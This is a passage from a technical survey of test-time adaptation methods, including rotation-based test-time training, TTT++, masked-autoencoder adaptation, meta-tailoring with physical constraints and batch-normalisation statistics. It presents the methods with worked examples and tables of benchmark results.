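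Sun and colleagues attribute their advantage to the fact that UDA-SS must find features that work for both source and target, while the online version can let its features for clean images deteriorate because no more clean images are coming. They conclude that forgetting the source may even be useful. The comparison doesn't isolate this factor or explain the two cases where UDA-SS did better. One possible reason for those is that UDA-SS had fully adapted before its first prediction, whereas the online version's average includes the early images.

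### Video frames and a subtle natural shift

The corruptions are artificial, so Sun and colleagues also tested on two collections of unaltered images. One contains frames from 1,109 short video clips of 30 kinds of object. The ImageNet network classified 62.7% correctly with recognition training only, 63.5% with joint training, 63.8% with test-time training and 64.3% with the online version.

The other collection, CIFAR-10.1, consists of 2,000 new photographs, collected by following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as possible. People notice no difference between the two sets, but models make about twice as many errors on the new one. The error rate was 17.4% with recognition training only, 16.7% with joint training and 15.9% with test-time training. The gain from test-time training over joint training amounts to 16 images. Sun and colleagues describe it as small relative to the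 drop in accuracy between the two sets, but as the first improvement any method had made to an existing model on CIFAR-10.1. The gains on both collections are much smaller than those on artificial corruptions.

### When a step on one task helps the other

A step that improves rotation prediction may not improve recognition. Sun and colleagues give a condition under which it does, based on the inner product of the two losses' gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The inner product is positive when the two losses push the shared parameters in broadly the same direction.

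Their theorem assumes that the main loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters do, and that neither gradient is longer than G. If the inner product exceeds some ε > 0 for a test example, one step on the self-supervised loss with learning rate η = ε/(βG²) lowers the main loss. The reason is the inequality

l_m(θ − η∇l_s) ≤ l_m(θ) − η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩ + ½η²β‖∇l_s‖²

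The second term on the right is the benefit of moving in a helpful direction, and the third is the possible damage from moving too far. With the stated η, the benefit exceeds ε²/(βG²) and the damage is at most ε²/(2βG²).

A model with two shared parameters shows the effect. The input is x = 1, and the shared layer A = (1, 1) turns it into two features, both 1. The main branch v = (1, 1) adds them and predicts 2. The correct answer is y₁ = 3, so the main loss is ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5. The self-supervised branch w = (1, 0) uses only the first feature, so it predicts 1. Its label, which the model can compute from the input, is y₂ = 2, so its loss is also 0.5.

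The gradient of the self-supervised loss with respect to A is (−1, 0), and that of the main loss is (−1, −1), so their inner product is 1. A step of 0.1 on the self-supervised loss changes A to (1.1, 1). The main prediction becomes 2.1 and the main loss falls to 0.405. A step of 1 changes A to (2, 1), which gives the correct answer, 3, and reduces the main loss to zero. A step of 3 would give a prediction of 5 and raise the main loss to 2.

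Now suppose w = (−1, 0) and y₂ = 0. The self-supervised branch predicts −1, and its loss is again 0.5. Its gradient is (1, 0), so the inner product is −1. A step of 0.1 changes A to (0.9, 1), which lowers the main prediction to 1.9 and raises the main loss to 0.605. In both cases the step lowers the self-supervised loss from 0.5 to 0.405, so that loss alone does not show whether the update helps or harms the main task.

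Deep networks are not convex, so Sun and colleagues tested the condition experimentally. For each of the 75 test sets in CIFAR-10-C, they computed the average inner product of the gradients and the improvement from adaptation. The correlation was 0.93 for the version with resets and 0.89 for the online version, which is good evidence that gradient alignment determines which test sets benefit. However, the inner product can't be used to decide whether to adapt after deployment, because computing the gradient of the main loss requires the label.

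### Images on which rotation gives no useful signal

Sun and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 network on seven of the classes in the video collection. Compared with joint training, test-time training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% and on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%. Accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%.

Most of the airplane pictures had black margins on two sides, which a network can use to guess the rotation without examining the airplane. Other pictures show an airplane in an empty sky, and even people often cannot tell whether they have been rotated. The task was therefore either trivial or impossible, and it did not lead to better features for recognising airplanes. Accuracy on cars did not change either, and this explanation does not obviously apply to them.

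*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* identifies the same problem in ImageNet. A visible horizon can make rotation too easy to predict, while a frog or lizard photographed from above looks equally plausible at every angle. Test-time training with rotation prediction reduced accuracy on five classes that look much the same at any rotation.

### Keeping the features close to those the classifier knows

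Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) showed in *TTT++* that the updates can also do harm by changing the features too much for the main branch. This branch stays fixed, so it works only if the features it receives resemble those from training, which the rotation loss does not ensure. If adaptation goes far enough, the features may become unusable for the main task even as they become excellent for the self-supervised one.

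One demonstration of the failure used two interlocking crescents of points. The main task was to identify which crescent a point belonged to, and the self-supervised task was to identify which side of a separating line it was on. A small network solved both almost perfectly. All the points were then moved and rotated. In one severe case, plain test-time training pushed the decision boundary further from the correct position. The modified method raised accuracy from 50% to 93%.

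The modification stores a compact summary of the source. After training, TTT++ computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features and keeps them with the model. At test time it minimises

L_s + λ_z (‖μ_z − μ′_z‖² + ‖Σ_z − Σ′_z‖²) + λ_s (‖μ_s − μ′_s‖² + ‖Σ_s − Σ′_s‖²)

where the primes mark values from test images, z refers to the output of the shared layers and s to that of the self-supervised branch. This resembles CORAL but requires no source images. Estimating a covariance takes many examples, so the method also keeps a queue of features from recent batches. On CIFAR-100 images in fog, accuracy with batches of 64 was 59.7% without a queue and 64.0% with a queue of 16 batches.

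TTT++ also replaces rotation with *contrastive learning*. It makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar features, while making the features of different images dissimilar. Liu and colleagues justify a more informative task with a worst-case result. If the features end up containing nothing about the class except what the self-supervised label reveals, the main accuracy is

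Σ_s P(s) Σ_c P(c | s)²

where s is the self-supervised label and c the class. With two classes, if each value of s points to one of them with 90% probability, accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A rotation angle reveals nothing about the class, so with ten equally common classes the formula gives 10 × 0.1² = 10%, which is chance. The result assumes well-aligned features and describes an extreme amount of adaptation, but it shows why more steps on a poorly related task can be dangerous.

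The table gives the accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured with a ResNet-50. VisDA-C tests a model on real images after training on images of computer-generated objects, and its figures are averages over 12 classes. Tent lowers the entropy of predictions, and SHOT is a source-free method that uses pseudo-labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10.1 | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
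| No adaptation | 70.9% | 38.8% | 87.9% | 41.3% |
| Test-time training with rotation | 85.7% | 59.6% | 89.0% | not reported |
| Tent | 87.4% | 63.7% | 86.6% | 57.3% |
| SHOT | 85.3% | 61.9% | 88.9% | 75.0% |
| Feature alignment only | 88.1% | 64.2% | 87.9% | 60.4% |
| Contrastive task only | 89.3% | 63.1% | 90.3% | 74.3% |
| TTT++ | 90.2% | 65.9% | 90.5% | 77.5% |

The contrastive task accounts for most of the gain on the natural shifts, while alignment helps more on CIFAR-100-C. Alignment also has a problem known from domain adaptation, which is that class proportions can differ between the training and test data. The analysis in *TTT++* assumes that they stay the same.

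In *CTA*, Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) directly measured the conflict between the self-supervised task and classification. They tracked how far the class centres of an ordinary Y-shaped network's features were from those its classifier had learned. Over 20 rounds of self-supervised updates, the distance grew from 83.0 to 107.5.

To fix this, they train two separate networks of the same design, one on labels and the other on the contrastive task. They then freeze the supervised network and train the contrastive one to produce matching features for the same image, so that the classifier can use them. At test time, the contrastive loss updates all of the contrastive network. The distance between its features and the classifier's started larger, at 192.1, but fell slightly to 190.4 as the network adapted.

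This method reached 87.4% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 66.0% for a baseline without adaptation and 82.9% for ReC-TTT, the best earlier method in the comparison. About six points of the gain over the baseline came from the aligned contrastive network, which scored 71.7% before any adaptation. On CIFAR-100-C the method averaged 64.0%, compared with 60.7% for ReC-TTT, but older methods did better on four corruptions, including impulse noise.

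Barbeau and colleagues also found that all four earlier methods, including TTT++, did worse than the unadapted network under defocus blur and zoom blur, where that network was already more than 90% accurate. TTT++ averaged 81.5% in their experiment, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 90.2% with a different training set-up. Absolute scores from different papers therefore don't reliably show which method is better.

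### Reconstructing hidden parts of the image

*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* replaced rotation prediction with a task that is rarely trivial or impossible. A *masked autoencoder* divides an image into patches, hides 75% of them, and predicts the missing pixels from the rest, which is possible because neighbouring parts of natural images are related. The loss is the average squared difference between predicted and true pixels in the hidden patches.

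The method starts with a large vision transformer that has already learned the reconstruction task on ImageNet. The researchers freeze it and train a recognition branch on top with labelled images. Training the whole network for recognition gave better accuracy without adaptation. But the shared layers would then have specialised in recognition, and reconstruction at test time would have destroyed features that the recognition branch relied on.

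For each test image, the method makes a batch of 128 copies with different random masks, takes 20 gradient steps on the reconstruction loss, predicts from the unmasked image and resets the weights. It uses no other augmentation. Accuracy kept improving beyond 20 steps under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but eventually fell under AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. The difference matters because a single unlabelled image offers no way to choose a stopping point.

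Average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity rose from 32.1% to 43.3%. The method gained these 11 points without carrying anything over between images, whereas rotation prediction with resets had gained two points on a much smaller network. Accuracy under frosted-glass blur, where online rotation training had not helped, rose from 18.4% to 36.9%. Accuracy under the contrast corruption remained low, rising only from 6.4% to 9.8%.

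The method also helped on natural shifts. It raised accuracy from 15.3% to 21.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that popular models tend to misclassify, and from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. On school yearbook portraits from different decades, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

The researchers also criticised the gradient theorem because it replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, a task whose gradients happen to align. They offered an explanation based on *bias and variance*. A fixed model is biased towards the source. A model trained only on the test input has no such bias, but it has high variance because one input is a very noisy sample. The best model is a compromise between the two.

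Their theorem uses a linear model in which the right answer is the size of the input along its main direction of variation, u₁. Some unknown rotation or reflection then corrupts the input x into x̃. The adapted model takes its main direction from a mixture of the source covariance Σ and the test input:

M(α) = (1 − α) Σ + α x̃x̃ᵀ

With α = 0 this is the fixed model. The theorem states that some α > 0 gives a strictly lower average error.

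For example, let the source vary along two axes with variances 4 and 1, so that u₁ = (1, 0). The correct output for the input (2, 0) is 2. Rotating the input by 30 degrees gives (1.73, 1), and the fixed model outputs 1.73. With α = 0.2, the main direction of M turns by about 7 degrees towards the test input, and the output becomes 1.84. With α = 1, the model would always output the full length of the input, treating all variation as signal. The theorem gives no way to choose α, and it covers only linear models and very regular data. The paper acknowledges that reconstruction may not give useful features for every task and every shift.

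Later work changed what the model reconstructs. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), Continual-MAE masks the patches on which the model is least certain and predicts their edge directions instead of raw pixels. The same survey cautions that edges may carry too little meaning when the shift is severe. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) learns the task instead of choosing it by hand. An inner loop trains on each training image as though it were a test image, and an outer loop adjusts the self-supervised task so that this inner training improves the main task. The same construction later became a component of sequence models.

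### Real video and short memories

Each of Sun and colleagues' streams had the same corruption throughout, so more images always helped. In real video, the scene changes. *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied masked autoencoding to video frames in order. The model first learned the main task from labelled still images. For each video frame, it then starts from the parameters it had after the previous frame and takes one gradient step on the current frame and the 15 before it, which together cover 1.6 seconds.

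The main tasks included outlining each object (instance segmentation) and labelling every pixel while keeping objects separate (panoptic segmentation). On a new set of long videos of daily life, online training raised the instance score from 16.7 to 37.6 and the panoptic score from 13.9 to 21.7. Resetting the model after every frame gave 35.4 and 20.1, so most of the improvement came from training on single frames.

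Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all the frames of a video, including future ones, before it made any predictions. It scored 33.6 and 19.6, below the online model, although it had strictly more information. They attribute this to a trade-off between bias and variance. Training on more frames makes the gradient less noisy, but frames from another room or street bias the model towards scenes that are irrelevant to the current frame. This result is much more direct evidence for the value of forgetting than the comparison with UDA-SS. The benefit of forgetting depends on neighbouring frames being similar, and Wang and colleagues treat each video as a separate unit.

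Processing the whole window at every frame takes a lot of compute. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (Modi, Noel and colleagues, 2026) processes only three frames at each step. When a frame leaves the window, the model takes a step that restores the features it had before adapting to that frame. The model also predicts the next frame from the current one, and adapts only when surprise is more than one standard deviation above its recent average. Surprise is the product of two terms: one grows with the pixel error of the prediction, and the other with the difference between the current features and those at the last adaptation. A shaking camera produces a large pixel error but similar features, so surprise stays low, while a cut to a new scene raises both terms.

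On the videos of Wang and colleagues, this method scored 45.1 for instance segmentation and 29.6 for panoptic segmentation. It took 0.7 seconds per frame, compared with 4.1 for the sliding window. The difference in speed cannot come from adaptation alone, because Modi and colleagues list 1.8 seconds for the model without adaptation. Modi and colleagues also built a collection of city walks lasting up to three hours, because earlier test videos were at most about five minutes long.

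Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Remembering by Reconstructing*, use the reconstruction loss at test time only to adjust how a model mixes its adapters (small sets of added weights). They first train a general model, then a separate adapter for each known environment, using labelled data and the masked-autoencoder task together. An adapter trained for one environment becomes worse at reconstructing the others, so reducing the reconstruction error at test time shifts the mix towards the adapter that suits the current scene. The model takes one step on this loss every 16 frames and updates only the mixing weights. With so few numbers to change, a bad update can do only limited damage, but the model cannot learn a condition that none of its adapters covers.

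## From 2020: tailoring a model to each query

The methods in the previous section adapt a model because its inputs have changed. Alet and colleagues started from a problem that arises even when the inputs stay the same. Researchers often add an *auxiliary loss* to the task loss to express something they know about correct answers. For example, the loss for a network that predicts the motion of planets can include a penalty whenever a prediction changes the total energy of the system. Training lowers this penalty only on the training examples, so the network may still violate conservation of energy on a new input. The auxiliary loss therefore has its own generalisation gap, as the task loss does. Training on the sum of the two losses also means that the task loss, which is the real objective, is no longer minimised alone.

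The energy penalty depends only on the input and the network's own prediction, so a program can lower it on a new input before returning an answer. This removes the gap in the auxiliary loss, because the optimisation uses the same input that needs a prediction.

### Tailoring and meta-tailoring

Tailoring works as follows:

1. Ordinary supervised training produces parameters θ̂.
2. When a query x arrives, the model takes a few gradient steps on an unsupervised loss for that query alone. With one step, θ_x = θ̂ − λ∇L_tailor(x, θ̂).
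3. The model predicts f(x) with the parameters θ_x.
4. The next query starts again from θ̂.

Vapnik's transductive learning would repeat the whole of training for every query, whereas tailoring reuses it.

In plain tailoring, the original training makes no allowance for the steps that will follow. *Meta-tailoring* includes them. It looks for the parameters that give the lowest task loss after tailoring:

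θ̂ ∈ argmin_θ Σ_i L_sup( f_τ(θ, L_tailor, x_i)(x_i), y_i )

Here τ(θ, L_tailor, x_i) denotes the parameters after tailoring θ to x_i. The inner loop minimises the unsupervised loss on one input, and the outer loop minimises the task loss over the training set. The inner loss must be computable from what is available at test time, but the outer loss may use labels that exist only during training. This rule applies to such nested methods in general and also appears in *Optimization Encoders* (2026).

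Suppose a model has one parameter θ and outputs it for every query. There are two training queries, with correct answers 4 and 6. The tailoring loss is (θ − 2)² on the first and (θ − 6)² on the second, and one step moves θ halfway to the minimum. Ordinary training picks θ = 5, which is wrong by 1 on both queries. Tailoring then gives 3.5 and 5.5, each wrong by 0.5. Meta-tailoring picks θ = 6, from which the same step gives exactly 4 and 6. Without the step, θ = 6 would be a worse choice than 5. The tailoring loss on the first query has its minimum at the wrong answer, but the outer loop's choice of θ compensates for this.

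The nested structure comes from *meta-learning*, which trains a model to adapt to many tasks, usually from a few labelled examples of each. In meta-tailoring, each query is its own task, and both loops use the same example with different losses.

### CNGRAD

Graphics processors are fast because they apply the same weights to a whole batch of inputs. If tailoring changed every weight, a batch of 64 queries would need 64 different networks. CNGRAD, named after *conditional normalisation*, avoids this by giving each hidden unit a scale γ and a shift β, so that an output h becomes γh + β. The inner loop changes only the scales and shifts, separately for each query, and the outer loop trains all the other weights. The scales start at 1 and the shifts at 0, so inserting them into a trained network leaves its predictions unchanged.

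The scales and shifts add only about 0.2% to the number of parameters in the planetary network below. Even so, Alet and colleagues proved that in a fully connected network with one output and enough units per layer, adjusting only the scales and shifts can bring the tailoring loss as low as adjusting every weight could, for almost any setting of the other weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the minimum, but it implies that adjusting only a few parameters doesn't prevent a model from fitting a bad tailoring loss too closely.

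Taking s gradient steps requires s + 1 forward passes and s backward passes, so prediction with ten steps takes about 21 times as long as without adaptation. If only the last of H similar layers adapts, prediction takes 1 + 2s/H times as long, or 1.08 times for two steps in a 50-layer network.

### Predicting the motion of five planets

Alet and colleagues simulated systems of five planets in two dimensions. A network with three hidden layers predicted the state one time step later from the planets' positions, velocities and masses. The tailoring loss was the absolute difference in total energy and momentum between the input state and the predicted one. The table gives the mean squared error on test data.

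| Method | Steps at prediction time | Error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0.041 | |
| Changing the output directly | 50 | 0.041 | 0.7% |
| One shared update on 6,400 test samples | 50 | 0.040 | 3.6% |
| Tailoring | 1 | 0.040 | 1.9% |
| Tailoring | 10 | 0.038 | 7.5% |
| Meta-tailoring | 0 | 0.030 | 26.3% |
| Meta-tailoring | 1 | 0.029 | 29.9% |
| Meta-tailoring | 10 | 0.026 | 36.0% |

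The comparison is fair to ordinary training because that baseline included the physics penalty as an auxiliary loss, at its best weight, and the researchers copied its other settings for the tailored models. But they ran each method only twice. They also drew the training and test trajectories at random from the same collection, so the experiment involves no distribution shift.

Almost three quarters of the gain from meta-tailoring is present before the model takes any adaptation steps at prediction time, so a user can skip them and get most of the benefit at normal speed. Taking the ten steps cuts the meta-tailored model's error by a further 13%. Alet and colleagues conjecture that including the adaptation in training steers the model towards solutions that generalise better.

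Changing the output directly barely helped because conservation constrains the prediction only weakly. The prediction consists of 20 numbers, a position and a velocity in two dimensions for each planet. Energy is one number and momentum is two, so conserving them leaves 17 directions in which the prediction can be wrong. A model that outputs its input unchanged conserves both perfectly, although the planets have moved. Changing the parameters works better because all 20 numbers depend on the same parameters, so a change that corrects the energy also alters the rest of the prediction, in a way that reflects what the network learned from data.

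### Why more data helps one method and hurts the other

The shared update used the same physics loss as tailoring and learned from 6,400 test samples, but it gained 3.6% after 50 steps, while tailoring gained 6.3% after five. If the network predicts 1% too much energy for one system and 1% too little for another, separate updates can correct both errors. With a shared update, the two corrections may partly cancel because both systems have to use the same parameters.

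In test-time training, more images help because they share a condition, such as fog. Tailoring adapts the model to satisfy a known constraint on each query, without estimating a shared condition, so it makes sense on training queries as well as test queries. One possible use is adapting to a distribution shift.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem in *Tailoring* bounds the average task loss on new inputs by a weighted average of two quantities, and it holds with high probability for any choice of weights. One is the average tailoring loss on new inputs after adaptation, rescaled so that it is never below the average task loss. The other is the task loss on the training set after adaptation, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. These terms are smaller when replacing one training example barely changes the model's losses.

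Ordinary training has a bound of the same form, but it can lower the unsupervised loss only on training inputs, and that improvement must then generalize to new ones. Meta-tailoring lowers the loss directly on each new input. The proof requires the same computation during training and prediction, so it covers meta-tailoring but not plain tailoring or test-time training.

The rescaling condition is hard to meet. Alet and colleagues show that a contrastive loss can meet it in problems with two classes, but a conservation loss meets it only weakly. Copying the input brings the conservation loss to zero but leaves a positive task loss, so the rescaled loss can never fall below the error of copying. For the planets, the first quantity in the bound therefore offers little support, and the evidence has to come from the experiment.

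### Friction, image features and certified robustness

A real pendulum loses energy to friction, so its energy is only approximately conserved. *Hamiltonian neural networks* conserve a form of energy by construction, which is too strict for a real pendulum. Alet and colleagues meta-tailored an ordinary network with three steps on a loss that penalizes changes in energy, and it predicted the pendulum's motion better than either the unmodified network or the Hamiltonian one. The number and size of the steps control how strictly the network conserves energy.

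The image classification experiment used a linear classifier on features from a network trained without labels by SimCLR, a contrastive method. In both training and testing, the method took three contrastive steps on 16 altered copies of each image to adjust the features before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of labelled images would have. Test-time training with rotation prediction lowered accuracy on the same features, more so at higher learning rates. There was no shift between training and test images to correct, and the update caused the mismatch between features and classifier that *TTT++* describes.

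A third application is defence against *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. *Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an image. If enough of them receive the same label, it certifies that no change smaller than some radius can alter the answer. Alet and colleagues added one tailoring step that made the features of an image more similar to those of its noisy copies. At the three noise levels they tested, the average certified radius on ImageNet rose from 0.470 to 0.494, from 0.720 to 0.819 and from 0.863 to 1.032. On CIFAR-10 it rose by between 8.6% and 19.2%. They ran these experiments only once because certifying an image takes 100,000 predictions. Other defences were stronger, such as MACER, which reached an average radius of 0.792 on CIFAR-10 at the highest noise level, compared with 0.546 for meta-tailoring.

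### Learning to adapt across groups

Meta-tailoring trains a model to adapt to single queries. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) applied the same idea to groups of inputs, such as the characters written by one person. The same handwritten shape can be an "a" from one writer and a "2" from another, so no fixed classifier can get both right. A classifier that adapts to other characters from the same writer can, if those characters show how that person writes.

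Each training step picks a group, draws a batch of K labelled examples from it, and adapts the model to the batch without using the labels. It then computes the task loss of the adapted model on the same examples, this time with labels, and updates the original parameters:

min over θ, φ of E [ (1/K) Σ_k ℓ( g(x_k; θ′), y_k ) ], with θ′ = h(θ, x_1, …, x_K; φ)

Here g is the prediction model and h is the adaptation procedure, which may have learned parameters φ of its own. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of h:

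- A context network turns each input into a vector, and the prediction model receives the average vector as an extra input.
- Batch normalisation uses the statistics of the current batch in training and in use, and each training batch comes from a single group.
- A gradient step lowers a loss that is itself a small trained network.

They tested on handwritten characters from 35 new writers, on CIFAR-10 images with 22 types of corruption after training on 56 other types, and on rotated digits. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

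| Method | New writers | New corruptions | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.9% / 80.1% | 49.6% / 69.8% | 74.3% / 93.6% |
| Test-batch statistics only | 66.9% / 81.1% | 62.5% / 79.4% | 75.1% / 93.9% |
| Test-time training with rotation | 64.1% / 83.4% | 66.6% / 75.6% | 81.1% / 95.4% |
| Adaptive, context network | 67.8% / 85.7% | 67.7% / 79.2% | 88.7% / 96.7% |
| Adaptive, batch statistics | 72.6% / 85.7% | 71.1% / 80.9% | 82.8% / 95.3% |
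| Adaptive, learned loss | 69.6% / 85.6% | 66.9% / 75.7% | 87.2% / 96.3% |

On the corruptions, recomputing the statistics on test batches already gave most of the average gain. Practising this step during training added only 1.5 points there, but 4.6 points on new writers. The corruption results are not comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, because they trained only on clean images. The test inputs don't have to arrive together. Models trained with batches of 50 came close to their full accuracy after 10 rotated digits, or after 25 images from a larger set of corrupted images.

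The method can help only if a group's inputs reveal something about how to label them. The training groups provide examples of which labelling goes with which kind of input, information that the unlabelled data in the impossibility theorems lack. These examples help only with groups that resemble those seen in training. According to *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023), a set of inputs is useful when a single input does not identify its environment, and more similar environments take more inputs to tell apart. In *Context is Environment* (2023), Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues dropped the explicit update. Their model receives earlier unlabelled test inputs as context, as a language model receives a prompt, and learns during training how to use them.

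### Learning the conserved quantity

Tailoring requires someone to write the constraint as a formula. That is easy for five planets with known positions, but hard for a video, where no simple formula over pixels expresses the conservation of mass. In *Noether Networks*, Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021) learned the constraint instead. The name refers to Emmy Noether's theorem, which links every continuous symmetry of a physical system to a conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved if the laws of motion don't change over time.

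The loss compares a learned quantity g of the starting state x_0 with the same quantity for each predicted state x̃_t:

L = Σ_t | g(x_0) − g(x̃_t) |²

The inner loop takes a step on this loss, and the outer loop adjusts both the predictor and g to make the final predictions more accurate. Searching only for a conserved quantity would be pointless, because a constant g is always conserved but has no gradient, so tailoring with it cannot improve the predictions. The outer loop instead favours quantities that improve the predictions, even if they are not exactly conserved.

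For a simulated pendulum with momentum p and angle q, the researchers generated 41,460 candidate formulas with consistent physical units. They kept the 210 that varied at least a hundred times less along real trajectories than along random ones, and tried meta-tailoring with each. The best was p² − 2.99 cos q, while the true energy is proportional to p² − 3.00 cos q. It reduced the prediction error from 0.0563 to 0.0423. On data from a real pendulum, the method found p² − 2.39 cos q and reduced the ordinary network's error more than tenfold, as much as a hand-written energy loss did.

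The gains were much smaller on video. With 311 training clips of objects sliding down a ramp, a neural g slightly improved all four measures of image quality, with larger gains for later frames. Heat maps suggested that g depended mostly on the sliding object.

A network can predict accurately and still violate such laws. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports a network that approximated the motion of simple systems but did not conserve energy. In the same paper, a network with a built-in energy structure recovered conserved quantities best from clean data. With 1% noise, a generic network did better on two of the three systems.

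### Constraints that hold while the prediction gets worse

Copying the input is an extreme case of satisfying a constraint with a wrong prediction. Groom and Oliveira (2026) found in *Only Linear Constraints Survive Coarse-Graining* that optimisation can produce a similar failure in practice. They trained networks to predict how a two-dimensional fluid moves, then adapted all the parameters to each test trajectory for up to 201 steps, using only the equations of motion. One of these equations, continuity, requires as much fluid to enter each point as leaves it.

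Adapting on continuity alone more than halved the violation of that equation, but the error over a 64-step prediction rose with all five random seeds, from 0.023 to 0.425. A uniform flow satisfies continuity at any speed, so the loss did not penalise changes in the average velocity, which grew a hundredfold.

Including the momentum equations closed that gap. The error after adaptation was then 0.017, but a plain network trained without physics reached 0.016. Adaptation took 66 seconds per trajectory, compared with 0.02 seconds for the plain network.

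Groom and Oliveira's other test used a constraint that was false for the data. They recorded a turbulent flow on a coarse grid, where most of its energy came from eddies too small for the grid to show. The equations in the loss left out this energy source, so lowering the loss removed energy from the predicted flow. After 64 steps, the finer visible scales held 0.20% of the energy, compared with 18.3% in the true flow.

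Their alternative is a *projection*, which makes the smallest change to each prediction that satisfies the linear constraints exactly. It added 4% to 7% to prediction time and reduced violations of continuity about a thousandfold compared with adaptation. It did not make long predictions more accurate, which fits the planetary result for changing the output directly. Exact constraints are still useful when other software relies on them, or when small violations would build up over many steps. *Learning Autoregressive Neural Operators on Solver-Defined Physical Constraint Manifolds* (2026) builds the constraint into each prediction step for this reason. Optimising at prediction time remains useful when the constraints are unknown during training, and *LyapuFlow* (2026) uses it to impose initial conditions and conservation laws on a generative model that was not trained with them. *Error-Conditioned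 Neural Solvers* (2026) gives the network the size of the violation as an input, so that it can learn what correction to make.

A rough estimate of the answer can also replace the constraint. In *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025) studied networks that predict the forces between atoms. On structures unlike most of their training data, four large models made force errors 2 to 10 times as large as usual, although two of them had trained on more than 100 million structures. At test time, the researchers update their network with gradient steps to match a quickly computed physical approximation for the new molecule. This improves the network's internal representation without slow quantum-mechanical calculations, and it significantly reduced errors on unfamiliar molecules. Because the approximation gives a specific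 value for each molecule, a network could not match it by copying the input or drifting at constant speed. The approximation helps only to the extent that it is related to the true forces despite its own errors.

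## From 2020: adapting an unmodified model through normalisation and entropy

Test-time training and meta-tailoring both change the original training, which many users of a model cannot do. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, give the example of a vision system for hospitals. Its developers may not know which scanner it will be used with, and rules may forbid hospitals from sharing their images. The size of the training data is another obstacle. According to *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, the source images of the VisDA-C benchmark take up 7,885 megabytes, while a model trained on them takes up 173 megabytes.

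### Normalising with the statistics of the test batch

A model with batch normalisation can adapt without gradient steps by replacing the means and standard deviations stored in its normalisation layers with those of the current test batch.

Suppose two equally common classes have the values −1 and +1 in one channel on the source data. The stored mean is 0 and the stored deviation is 1, and the next layer assigns negative values to the first class and positive values to the second. A shift then moves the classes to 2.5 and 3.5. With the stored statistics, both values remain positive, so the layer puts every image in the second class. The test batch has a mean of 3 and a deviation of 0.5, and normalising with these restores the values to −1 and +1. This works because the shift only moved and rescaled the values, and it requires a batch that contains both classes.

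Earlier work in domain adaptation had recomputed the statistics over a whole target dataset. In June 2020, two groups tested the idea on the corruption benchmarks with much smaller batches. One was Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. Small batches give noisy estimates, so they mixed the stored statistics with those of n test images:

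μ = N/(N + n) · μ_source + n/(N + n) · μ_test

and likewise for the variance. N acts as a number of imaginary source images. In the example above, with N = 16, a batch of 8 images gives a mean of 1, and a batch of 48 gives 2.25.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 62.2% when the normalisation statistics came from all 50,000 images with the same corruption. Combining the stored statistics with those of a single test image reduced it to 71.4%. Without the stored statistics, the adapted model needed about 8 images to match the unadapted one, and 16 to 32 to achieve most of the gain. All 25 standard ImageNet models that Schneider and colleagues tried improved, often by about ten points. For a ResNet-50 trained with heavy augmentation, the method reduced the error from 53.6% to 45.4%.

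Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features a model needs are mostly still present in corrupted images, but with the wrong mean and scale. If the corruption had destroyed the features, new statistics could not have restored the accuracy. Batch normalisation is not the cause of the accuracy loss. Networks with group normalisation, which stores no statistics, had an error of 72.4%, lower than the unadapted network with batch normalisation but much higher than the adapted one.

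Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reached 60.28% with the same architecture. They noted that large services already process inputs in batches for speed, so computing the test statistics adds almost no work. On CIFAR-10-C, batches larger than 100 images brought little further gain. Computing the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and then freezing them gave only slightly worse results, so the statistics must come from the right distribution but not necessarily from the images being classified. Updating the statistics in only the last normalisation layer made the model worse than updating none, because the earlier layers still passed on misaligned values.

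### Shifts that new statistics cannot correct

The method corrects a shift shared by all images in a batch. To test this, Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C into one mixed set. They also tested on ObjectNet, whose photographs differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once, and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. The table gives the error of a ResNet-50.

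| Test set | Stored statistics | Test statistics | Group normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, corruptions mixed | 61.1% | 60.9% | 57.3% |
| ObjectNet | 78.2% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8% | 59.9% | 61.2% |

On the mixed set, the average over all corruptions describes none of them well, and the gain disappears. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, the error stayed above 99%. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection that imitates the original ImageNet procedure, test statistics gave no improvement in Schneider and colleagues' experiments. In Nado and colleagues' experiments, which used smaller batches, they lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. The stored statistics were already right for those images, so replacing them only added noise.

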